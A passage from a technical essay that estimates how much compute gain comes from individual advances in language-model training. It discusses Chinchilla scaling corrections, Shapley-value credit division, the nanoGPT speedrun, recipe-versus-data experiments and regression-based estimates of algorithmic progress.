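| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 18× | 7.8× |

With the published constants, the two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, close to the scale of the original experiments. Below that, the older rule makes models too small instead of too large, and the gain rises again, to about 1.5× at 10¹⁷ operations. So the gain depends on scale, but it isn't a simple power of compute.

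Gundlach and colleagues also offer a shortcut for budgets from roughly 10²³ upwards:

$$M(C) \approx 6.13\times10^{-12}\,C^{0.508}.$$

At 10²³ this shortcut gives only 3.0×, compared with 7.3× from the full expression. It drops the size term, which is only 13 percent of the loss above the floor, but the sum is raised to the power 6.5, so the omission cuts the result by a factor of about 2.5. Even at 10²⁴ the shortcut gives 9.5× instead of 18×, so the full expression is safer.

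### An error in the fitted constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 models from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their fit has exponents of α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, coefficients of A = 482.01 and B = 2,085.43, and an irreducible loss of E = 1.8172.

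The published constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The original team confirmed this second mistake, which also explains their narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

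At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. By its constants, even Chinchilla used 1.2 times as much compute as it needed. The corrected formula gives about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

The correction nearly halves the estimated gain at 10²³ operations. Undoing the rounding lowers it from 7.3× to 5.6×, and completing the fit lowers it further to 3.9×. The older rule gives models very little text, so its estimated loss depends heavily on the data term, where most of the error was. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) also gives 3.9×. It uses Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a different collection of web text. The agreement is reassuring, though the runs come from the same laboratory.

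The 3.9× estimate could still be too low, because it uses the formula in the region where it fitted worst. At 10²³ operations, the older rule gives 0.34 tokens per parameter. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped all had fewer than 0.4, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute, for reasons nobody knows.

The estimate also extends the formula well beyond the fixed-budget experiments, which ended at 3 × 10²¹ operations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts held-out runs less accurately the further their compute is from the data used for the fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula. On one large collection of runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the first formula's, but the two were about equally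 inaccurate in the most distant predictions. The gain of 7.8× at 10²⁴ is therefore much less certain than the 1.5× at 10²¹.

### Did anyone follow the older rule?

The closed form assumes that developers followed the older rule exactly. For GPT-3's budget, that rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues noted that, because of hardware constraints, researchers usually train smaller models for longer than their rule implies. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used.

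According to Hoffmann and colleagues, many later teams copied GPT-3's token count of 300 billion and made the model larger. The older rule probably encouraged this, but the teams didn't follow its exponents. We get a better estimate by calculating, from the actual models' sizes and token counts, how much compute the best split between model size and data would have needed to reach the same predicted loss.

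| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain available, published constants | Gain available, corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 3.4× | 1.9× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3× | 2.9× |
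| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6× | 1.7× |

At GPT-3's compute budget, the estimated gain is 11× if we use the published constants and assume developers followed the older rule exactly. Correcting the constants reduces it to 5.5×, and using GPT-3's actual split between model size and data reduces it to 1.6×. The assumed split therefore affects this estimate more than the error in the fit does.

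The same two choices account for most of the disagreement in other estimates. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put the gain at 2× to 4× for the frontier models of the time. They minimized a loss formula for each rule at a given budget, then compared the compute needed for equal loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss in terms of model size and data describes models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving. Using it to split a budget of 10²³ operations gives about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 0.34 under the exact rule. With the published Chinchilla constants, the gain from correcting that split is 2.1×, compared with 7.3× for the exact rule's split.

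Ho and colleagues probably used something like this milder version, because they describe GPT-3 and PaLM as close to the older rule's recommendations. Their upper figure of 4×, for models at PaLM's scale, is also near the 3.6× calculated from the published constants for PaLM's actual split. The corrected constants would roughly halve it.

An estimate posted on an online forum, based on a corrected fit, puts the gain at 1.6× to 2×, which matches the figures for GPT-3 and Gopher in the table. Forethought reads the work of Gundlach and colleagues as showing a much larger gain, about 10× or more at frontier scale. The closed form passes 10× at about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. But at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated size of current frontier runs, following the older rule would mean training a model with 110 trillion parameters on about 740 billion tokens. The closed form gives a gain of about 270×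 over that model, but no developer would have built it.

### Training past the optimum

A developer can also depart from the compute-optimal split in the other direction, training a smaller model on more text so that it takes less computing power to run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, already needs considerably less computing power to run.

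Suppose a developer has 10²³ operations and trains a 9.1-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model with 23 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 6.2 × 10²² operations, so the developer uses 1.6 times as much compute as necessary. GPT-3's training exceeded the necessary compute by the same factor, but because it used too few tokens per parameter.

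Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this developer's smaller model saves about 28 billion operations on every token. After about 1.3 trillion tokens of use, the total saving equals the extra compute used to train it.

Comparing only the training compute of GPT-3 and this model would therefore show no gain from better allocation, even though the newer model's developer may have used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to choose the split. To include the benefit, an analyst has to add the compute for running each model to its training compute. An estimate for training alone should use the compute-optimal split and, if the models were trained past it, divide the gain by 1.6, which reduces a 2× gain to 1.25×.

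### The range to report

For training budgets of 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, a reasonable estimate of the gain over what large developers did before Chinchilla is about 2×, with a range of 1.5× to 3×. The range covers all five models in the table above but doesn't account for the possibility that the loss formula is wrong. For a developer who followed the older rule exactly, the estimate should be about 4× at 10²³ and 8× at 10²⁴, but such runs would have had too little text for the formula to be reliable. Between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, the gain is close to 1×.

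The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that it is lower for higher-quality data. On such data, the older models would have been closer to the optimum and the gain would have been smaller.

A lower estimate for the change of rule wouldn't reduce the total of 3,360× that Gundlach and colleagues give for progress up to 2023. That total includes 3.7× for the change of rule, at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, and 352× for the step from LSTMs to Transformers that follow the older rule. They get the second figure by adjusting a well-allocated Transformer for the older rule's inefficiency. With the corrected constants, the change of rule is worth about 2.4× at that budget and the step from LSTMs about 550×, so the product of the two stays the same.

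## Dividing credit among findings, and between recipe and data

Gundlach and colleagues got the factors for the Transformer and for the allocation rule by splitting the total gain, so the factors multiply back to that total. When a forecaster multiplies gains from separate experiments, the product can be far from what the whole recipe saves.

Gundlach and colleagues checked this on small Transformers. Multiplying their ablation gains for the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule gives 3.55×. But the modern recipe's gain over one with all four components reverted was only 1.33×.

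With the LSTM as the starting point, the predicted gain is 21.7× and the measured one is 7.9×. Almost all of this gap comes from the earlier failure of multiplication, where the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured one was 1.33×. The 21.7× is the 3.55× multiplied by a step of about 6.1× from the LSTM to the older-style Transformer. Multiplying 6.1 by 1.33 instead gives 8.1, which is close to the measured 7.9.

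The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The joint gain of 1.33× comes from fitted scaling curves, while the gains for single components come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual training curves give a joint gain of 2.7×. Using this closer comparison, the ablations overstate the total by a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2.7 using the fitted curves.

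### Dependence and overlap

Removing one component from a finished recipe can do more harm than its absence did in the old recipe, because people chose the other components to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might drive far worse than the original Model T, so anyone who tested the engine that way would overestimate how much engines have improved.

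Components can also substitute for one another. Suppose two methods both keep training stable. Each gives a 1.3× gain when added alone to the old recipe, but together they give only 1.35×, because either one fixes most of the problem. Multiplying the separate gains gives 1.69×, which is too high. Removing either method from the finished recipe reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.04, so an ablation would make both look nearly worthless.

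The components depend on one another if the effects of removing each one from the finished recipe multiply to more than the measured total. They overlap if the effects of adding each one to the old recipe multiply to more than that total.

The shortfall Gundlach and colleagues found isn't suitable as a general discount, because it came from components that depend on one another. Many papers report the gain from adding a method to an older recipe. When components depend on one another, multiplying those gains underestimates the total, and a discount would make the estimate worse.

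### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose that component A alone gains nothing over the old recipe (1×), B alone gains 1.1×, and the two together gain 1.33×. Logarithms are useful here because they turn gains that multiply into terms that add. The natural logarithms of the three gains are 0, 0.095 and 0.285.

One rule credits each component with what the finished recipe loses without it. Removing A leaves a gain of 1.1×, so A gets 1.33/1.1, or 1.21×. Removing B leaves 1.0×, so B gets the full 1.33×. Another rule credits each component with what it alone adds to the old recipe, which is 1.0× for A and 1.1× for B.

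The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components. A contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.190 if it comes second, for an average of 0.095, or 1.10×. B contributes 0.095 if it comes first and 0.285 if it comes second, for an average of 0.190, or 1.21×.

| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Product |
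| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last removed | 1.21× | 1.33× | 1.61× |
| First added | 1.00× | 1.10× | 1.10× |
| Shapley value | 1.10× | 1.21× | 1.33× |

Only the Shapley credits multiply to the measured total. With two components, the products from the other rules are off by the same factor, here 1.21, with one too high and the other too low.

For n components, let v(S) be the logarithm of the gain from adding the set S to the old recipe. The Shapley credit for component i is

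$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what i adds when the components in S are already in place. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those components come before i.

Which rule to use depends on the decision. A developer who wants to simplify a recipe needs the removal figure, which measures the compute saving that would be lost. A laboratory that still uses the old recipe and can adopt only one change needs the addition figure. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit for past progress, but it doesn't predict the result of any single change. For example, A's Shapley value of 1.10× is not the saving a laboratory would get by adding A.

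The Shapley value also takes many experiments. Four components can form 16 recipes, and Gundlach and colleagues tested at most six of them. As a shortcut, they scale down the logarithms of the individual gains by the same factor so that they add up to the logarithm of the joint gain. Normalization's credit is then about 1.17× if the joint gain is 1.33×, and 1.75× if the joint gain is 2.7×. In the two-component example, the shortcut gives 1.12× for A and 1.19× for B, which is close to the Shapley credits.

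The same rule can divide credit among broader inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to split progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. They found that better algorithms mattered roughly as much as more compute.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

If every finding builds on a recipe that already contains the earlier ones, the successive gains multiply exactly to the total. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), provides a long record of such gains. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as they can. To set a record, they must repeat the run enough times to show at the 1 percent significance level that the average loss meets the target.

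The records started from a 45-minute replication of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported an entry that cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 1.03× gain that brings the total speedup to about 35×.

| Record | Change | Minutes before → after | Gain |
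| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 24.9 → 22.3 | 1.12× |
| 6 | Muon's extra work spread across the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16× |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch library | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09× |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× |
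| 21 | Smaller batches | 2.992 → 2.933 | 1.02× |

Ratios are a better measure here than minutes. Records 2 and 12 each shortened the run by a factor of 1.43, but record 2 saved 13.6 minutes and record 12 only 2.2.

The credit for Muon depends on how many records it includes. The record that introduced Muon gained 1.26×, and adding records 4 and 6 brings the credit to 1.63×. Record 6 only reduced the time that Muon's own calculations took, so it would have been worth nothing without Muon. It corresponds to component A in the example above.

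This choice affects conclusions about where progress comes from. METR sorted the records by the origin of the idea, with help from an AI coding tool. The gain was 6.7× from ideas imported directly from papers or libraries, 3.0× from ideas that contestants adapted, and 1.6× from ideas they invented. Among the first 20 records, METR counts only Muon as an invention, so records 4 and 6 must be in the other groups. Moving them to the invented group would raise its gain from 1.6× to about 2.1×.

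METR also sorted the records by how hard the ideas were to find. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21× of the 31×, which leaves about 1.5× for deep ideas and breakthroughs. But the list contains only attempts that worked, so it doesn't show how much effort went into either group.

Many entries combine several changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with a rough saving for each. The savings add up to 19 seconds for machine-learning ideas and 9 for engineering. Three of the changes are at least partly in the same code submission, so the record times alone don't show how much each one saved. A programmer who goes by flukeskywalker has started rearranging the speedrun's changes in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* to get stronger simple baselines, because the official order mixes library upgrades with changes to the network.

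Descriptions of records can also be wrong about what the code does. METR reports that an AI system called Station found a setting for the attention window that the compiled program had ignored for months without anyone noticing.

### Retesting the speedrun's gains

After record 21, the organizers changed the timing rules. They began to count ten steps that contestants had run untimed, and they banned a slow compiler option. Record 21's code then took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. Record 20 had taken 2.992 minutes under the old rules, so anyone who compared times across the change would conclude that the smaller batches saved no time.

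Jordan also tried the recipe from 18 October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2 of the same size on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication, a gain of 2.5×. At the contest's usual size of 124 million parameters, the two records from that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the starting point. The targets differ, but the package seems to be worth less at the larger size. Jordan expects some of the contest's methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

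The 31× also depends on a weak baseline. The original replication used 10 billion tokens for 124 million parameters, about 80 per parameter, which is four times the usual compute-optimal amount. With that much text, even a modest improvement in loss saves a large share of the tokens. Part of Record 2's 1.43× came from tuning the learning rate, which corrects a poor setting in the baseline and isn't a new finding.

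In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimates that fewer operations explain nearly all the speed-up and that faster software contributed only about 1.1×. The token counts fit this estimate. By February 2025 the run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while the time had fallen 15-fold. Yet the PyTorch upgrade alone made the run 1.09× faster. Much of the other engineering work presumably offset the time that new parts of the model had added.

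The contest can't measure the effect of data, because the rules fix the training tokens. In January 2025 one contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, which nearly halved the vocabulary and saved operations in the model's first and last layers. Jordan lists the run separately because it broke this rule.

### Training old recipes on new text

Comparing recipes with data requires varying both, as Patel and Han did in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model with newer optimizer settings, normalization and position encoding. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a far larger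 crawl.

They trained combinations of recipe and data at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and tried all 49 pairs at 3.16 × 10¹⁸. Every run used the same tokenizer, passage length and batch size. For each pair, they varied the model size to find the compute-optimal split between model size and amount of training data, using loss on held-out text from the same collection. They tuned the learning rate on five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to predict it for other runs. They did not do this for OLMo-2, whose developers had published settings for small models.

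For the benchmark questions, Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They took the 2019 reference's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or text reached it. At 10¹⁹ operations, the gain was 12.0× for the text and 3.7× for the recipes.

Patel and Han warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty for recipes, because they tuned little beyond the learning rate. Some results are also odd. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ operations, although it had the lower loss on held-out educational web text. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including patents, medical papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think little of what a model learns from such text helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test would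 probably have ranked the collections differently.

The 12.0× reflects the better text in newer collections but almost none of the benefit of their larger size, because the budgets are too small to exhaust OpenWebText. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model would use up its 9 billion tokens at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, just above the largest budget. At larger scales, the benefit of having more text would grow, while the value of strict filtering may fall, as the experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest.

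### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and from text as mostly independent. Their evidence is a regression on the 49 pairs, in which the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88 percent of the variance in the scores.

If the compute gains from recipe and text were independent too, they would multiply to about 44×. But Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly, comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text. It grew by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is a third of the product. Their error bars are too small to explain the difference. The joint rate ranges from 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or 11× to 20× over six years, while the lowest values in the ranges for recipe and text multiply to 26×.

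Score gains can add up exactly even when compute gains don't multiply. Suppose that at some budget a new recipe adds 3 points to the score, new text adds 6, and both together add 9. If every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 6 points, the recipe matches the old score with 10^(3/6), or 3.2, times less compute, and the text does so with 10 times less. The compute gain from using both depends on how steeply the combined model's score rises with compute. If it also rises by 6 points per tenfold increase, the model needs 32 times less compute to match the old score. If it rises by 7.5 points, the model needs only 10^(9/7.5), or 16, times less.

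The regression is also a weak test of what happens at the extremes. The joint gain compares the oldest pair with the newest, while the regression averages over all 49. The 12 percent it leaves unexplained could include a sizeable interaction in the newest pair. Patel and Han trained each pair in the grid only once, so part of the 12 percent is noise.

If both single gains are measured from the 2019 pair, the 15× can be split in either order. Crediting the recipe first gives it 3.7× and leaves about 4.0× for the text. Crediting the text first gives it 12.0× and leaves only 1.25× for the recipe. The Shapley credits are about 7.0× for the text and 2.1× for the recipe. The text gets more credit in either order, though only barely when the recipe is credited first. This conclusion is more reliable than the claim that the text contributed three times as much as the recipe.

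### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

A year earlier, Beren Millidge (2025) had proposed the same kind of experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and predicted that data would matter more than the recipe. He objects to calling all progress that compute can't explain "algorithmic progress". His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that does vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 even though, he says, the two have almost the same architecture and training setup. He credits Qwen3's larger training set and, above all, the closer match between that data and the tasks models are tested on.

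Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably win on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Developers now pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and generate synthetic text aimed at particular skills. He estimates that two large data-labelling companies each have annual revenue of about $1 billion. He says he has no detailed evidence and calls his view "theoretically just vibes". He also sees signs that new methods, including reinforcement learning and Muon, have recently begun to contribute more.

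Patel and Han's results support Millidge's bet, but the two researchers tested a narrower kind of data progress. Most of their datasets are subsets of the same public web crawl, and they did not deliberately test synthetic text or expert answers, which Millidge considers central.

Epoch AI's newsletter calls Millidge's case the best one for the data explanation and adds the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute, a gain of more than 30×. That figure leaves out the compute for training the teacher, so it applies only to a developer who already has a teacher model. The newsletter expresses some doubt that data can explain the total, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

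DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared text collections, provides evidence from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues report that the project claimed a 10× gain for its own new collection, but that most older web collections were within 3× of one another between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations. This is compatible with the 12.0× from Patel and Han, whose newest collection dates from 2025. It also suggests that much of the gain came late, from a few carefully filtered collections, and that a study of progress up to 2023 would miss most of it.

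The measure of progress also affects how much credit data gets. Byrnes argues in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data only slightly improves loss on a fixed text. Better data may therefore account for little of a trend in loss but much of the trend in benchmark scores over the same years.

Gundlach also separates the quality of the text from how developers use it. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of educational web pages. GPT-2 is thought to have used about 100 billion. But OpenAI probably went through its smaller collection about ten times, and a model learns less from repeated text. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, was worth 2× to 4×, and that better text and better use of it together were worth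 about 10× or more at some scales.

### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

The same uncertainty affects the cost comparison between GPT-2 and Karpathy's nanochat. nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. The cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5× a year, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2026).

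Byrnes checked only that his rough split of this fall was plausible. A 2024 replication offers a partial test because it lies between the two endpoints. Gundlach puts its cost at $672 and the original's at up to $50,000. He attributes about 11× of the difference to cheaper hardware, 3× to better text and fewer repetitions, and the remaining 2.25× to software that uses the chips better.

The cost fell another 9.2×, from $672 to nanochat's $73. Chip rental fell from about $3.44 to $3.00 an hour, which leaves 8× to explain. Both models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, so most of that 8× should come from the recipe and the software. Many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun.

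| Source of the saving | Byrnes | Gundlach's figures to 2024, extended to nanochat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | about 13× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.25× up to 2024 |
| Data | 8× | 3×, including fewer repetitions |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | about 8×, including software after 2024 |

On the second split, learning algorithms gained more than data did. This split isn't clearly better than Byrnes's, because the target was HellaSwag in the 2024 replication but is CORE in nanochat, and Gundlach says his inputs could be off by a factor of four. It also assigns credit in the order of events, and the better text came before most of the new recipe. If later changes to the recipe work especially well on clean text, this order gives the recipe credit that a Shapley split would divide between recipe and data. Training the 2019 recipe on FineWeb-Edu, and the nanochat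 recipe on a copy of GPT-2's text, would give a much firmer answer than either column.

### Why does Gopher beat later open models?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, reaches the same HellaSwag score as two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. This is despite DeepMind giving Gopher too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, while Cerebras-GPT followed the Chinchilla rule. The commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain the difference, and saw the difference as evidence of a large efficiency gain made without distillation or synthetic data.

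Byrnes replied that the training text could explain it. Gopher's training collection contained a great deal of news and about 20 times as much text from books as The Pile, which the two open families used. He also accepted that DeepMind may have had better settings or unpublished methods. The commenter thought the open teams were behind where DeepMind had been in 2021, rather than making a simple mistake.

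The comparison can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the training text, because Gopher differs from the other models in both. But the results from Patel and Han make the data explanation more likely. In their experiment, The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText on everyday English questions, and HellaSwag is a test of that kind. If the data explanation is right, part of the tenfold gap would disappear on a test of medical or legal text, which The Pile contains more of. Training a model on The Pile with Gopher's published recipe would show how much of the gap remains when the text is the same.

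## Checking single findings against the historical record

Each estimate so far has been of the compute saved by one particular change. Researchers can check these estimates against the historical record. A researcher picks a level of performance, looks up how much training compute models from different years needed to reach it, and calculates how fast that amount has fallen. If the multipliers for single findings are right and the list of findings is complete, the product of the multipliers should roughly equal the total fall.

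The total is a residual, because it includes every improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure productivity. The Solow residual is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Both residuals also include errors. For instance, if a test becomes easier over the years, the change looks like better methods.

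### Early estimates from image recognition

In an early estimate of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The result depends on the chosen performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an easier or harder target could change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new method's saving looks small. The saving looks much larger for a hard target, because the old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

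Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to many classifiers at once. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months. The 95 percent interval was 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an 8× to 1.4× reduction in compute each year.

### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models from over 200 papers and could use 231 of them. For each, they recorded the number of parameters N, the size of the training set D, the publication date and the loss on one of three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. They kept at most three models per paper so that a few large studies wouldn't dominate.

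They then fitted a scaling law in which both terms shrink over time:

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-at} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-bt}.$$

Here t is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. The constants a and b measure how much the loss falls each year when parameters and data stay fixed. One year of better methods has the same effect on the second term as multiplying the data by e^(b/β). In the paper's revised version, b is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so a given amount of data becomes about 3.5 times as effective each year. The first term contributes almost nothing in this fit. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves about every 6.6 months, close to the published median of 6.1 months.

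The researchers tried about 90 variants of this formula. To choose between them, they left out one model at a time and checked how well each variant predicted that model's loss. Several did about equally well, so they also combined the estimates from different variants. The table gives the halving times in months, with 95 percent intervals.

| | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
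| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) |
| Combined formulas | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) |

Both abstracts give a halving time of about 8 months, or 2.8× a year, but the interval grew from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. Most of this change arises because the first abstract gives a 95 percent interval for the preferred formula and the second gives a 90 percent interval for the combined formulas. Between versions, Ho and colleagues also corrected errors in the data and combined a wider variety of formulas. They are sceptical of the 2-month end of the interval, which would mean a 64-fold saving every year.

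The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the older interval. It states that algorithmic efficiency has improved by roughly 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the first version's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, whereas the revised interval corresponds to 1.5–64× a year.

The estimate is also sensitive to how the researchers count data, because some models went through their training text hundreds of times. If D is the number of tokens a model processed, instead of the size of its training set, the median halving time drops to 3 months. If the researchers also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't give the number of passes, the interval includes the possibility of no progress. They had reason to prefer the size of the training set, because later passes teach a model little.

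A simpler calculation gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues found later models that matched the performance of two older ones and compared their training compute directly. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months in one case and every 16.6 months in the other, which are efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Each figure is based on only a handful of models.

### How the formula isolates the Transformer

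To estimate the value of the Transformer, Ho and colleagues multiplied the whole loss by a constant between 0 and 1 for Transformers only. The dataset had 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and similar networks. In the revised fit, being a Transformer lowers the loss by 5.4 percent. The fitted exponents are so small that this reduction is worth 9.6× in compute at 10²⁵ operations, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3× to 34.5×.

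Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77× for 2017 compute budgets and compare this with a 60× gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the nearest figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is 61×, which they quote from Hernandez and Brown; their own estimate is 9.6×. The 61× figure compares a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 translation model, so it includes three years of other improvements.

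The two methods can give such different estimates because the constant captures only a sudden drop in loss. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, as the LSTM experiments suggest, the formula can only count the extra advantage as an effect of the date or of compute itself. Ho and colleagues also tried a variant with separate exponents for Transformers. It predicted the left-out models about as well as the original, so we can't tell from their data which description is right.

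Ho and colleagues could attempt this estimate only because the Transformer's effect is large and their dataset contains many models with and without it. The same approach would not work for a small finding such as the switch from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. In their main fit, a year of progress lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by around 10 percent. The switch was worth 1.09× in the earlier ablations, which equals about one month of progress at 2.8× a year, so it should lower perplexity by about 0.9 percent. But they cite a case in which a different way of cleaning up the test text lowered perplexity by 10 percent. Such differences between papers would completely hide the effect of RMSNorm.

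More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because developers adopt findings together. If most models after a certain date use both RMSNorm and rotary position encoding, a regression can't separate their effects on the loss. Ho and colleagues could not even reliably distinguish progress in using parameters from progress in using data. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of the dataset, a higher estimate for one came with a lower estimate for the other, and only the combined rate was reasonably stable. They recommend experiments to measure the effect of specific innovations.

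### When better developers also train larger models

The formula assumes that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. The regression then mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of scale.

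Suppose, for example, that laboratories A and B each train one model a year. A's methods are always twice as efficient as B's, and A uses ten times as much compute. Every year, both laboratories double their efficiency and quadruple their compute.

| Laboratory and year | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first year | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, first year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
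| A, second year | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| B, second year | 4 | 2 | 8 |

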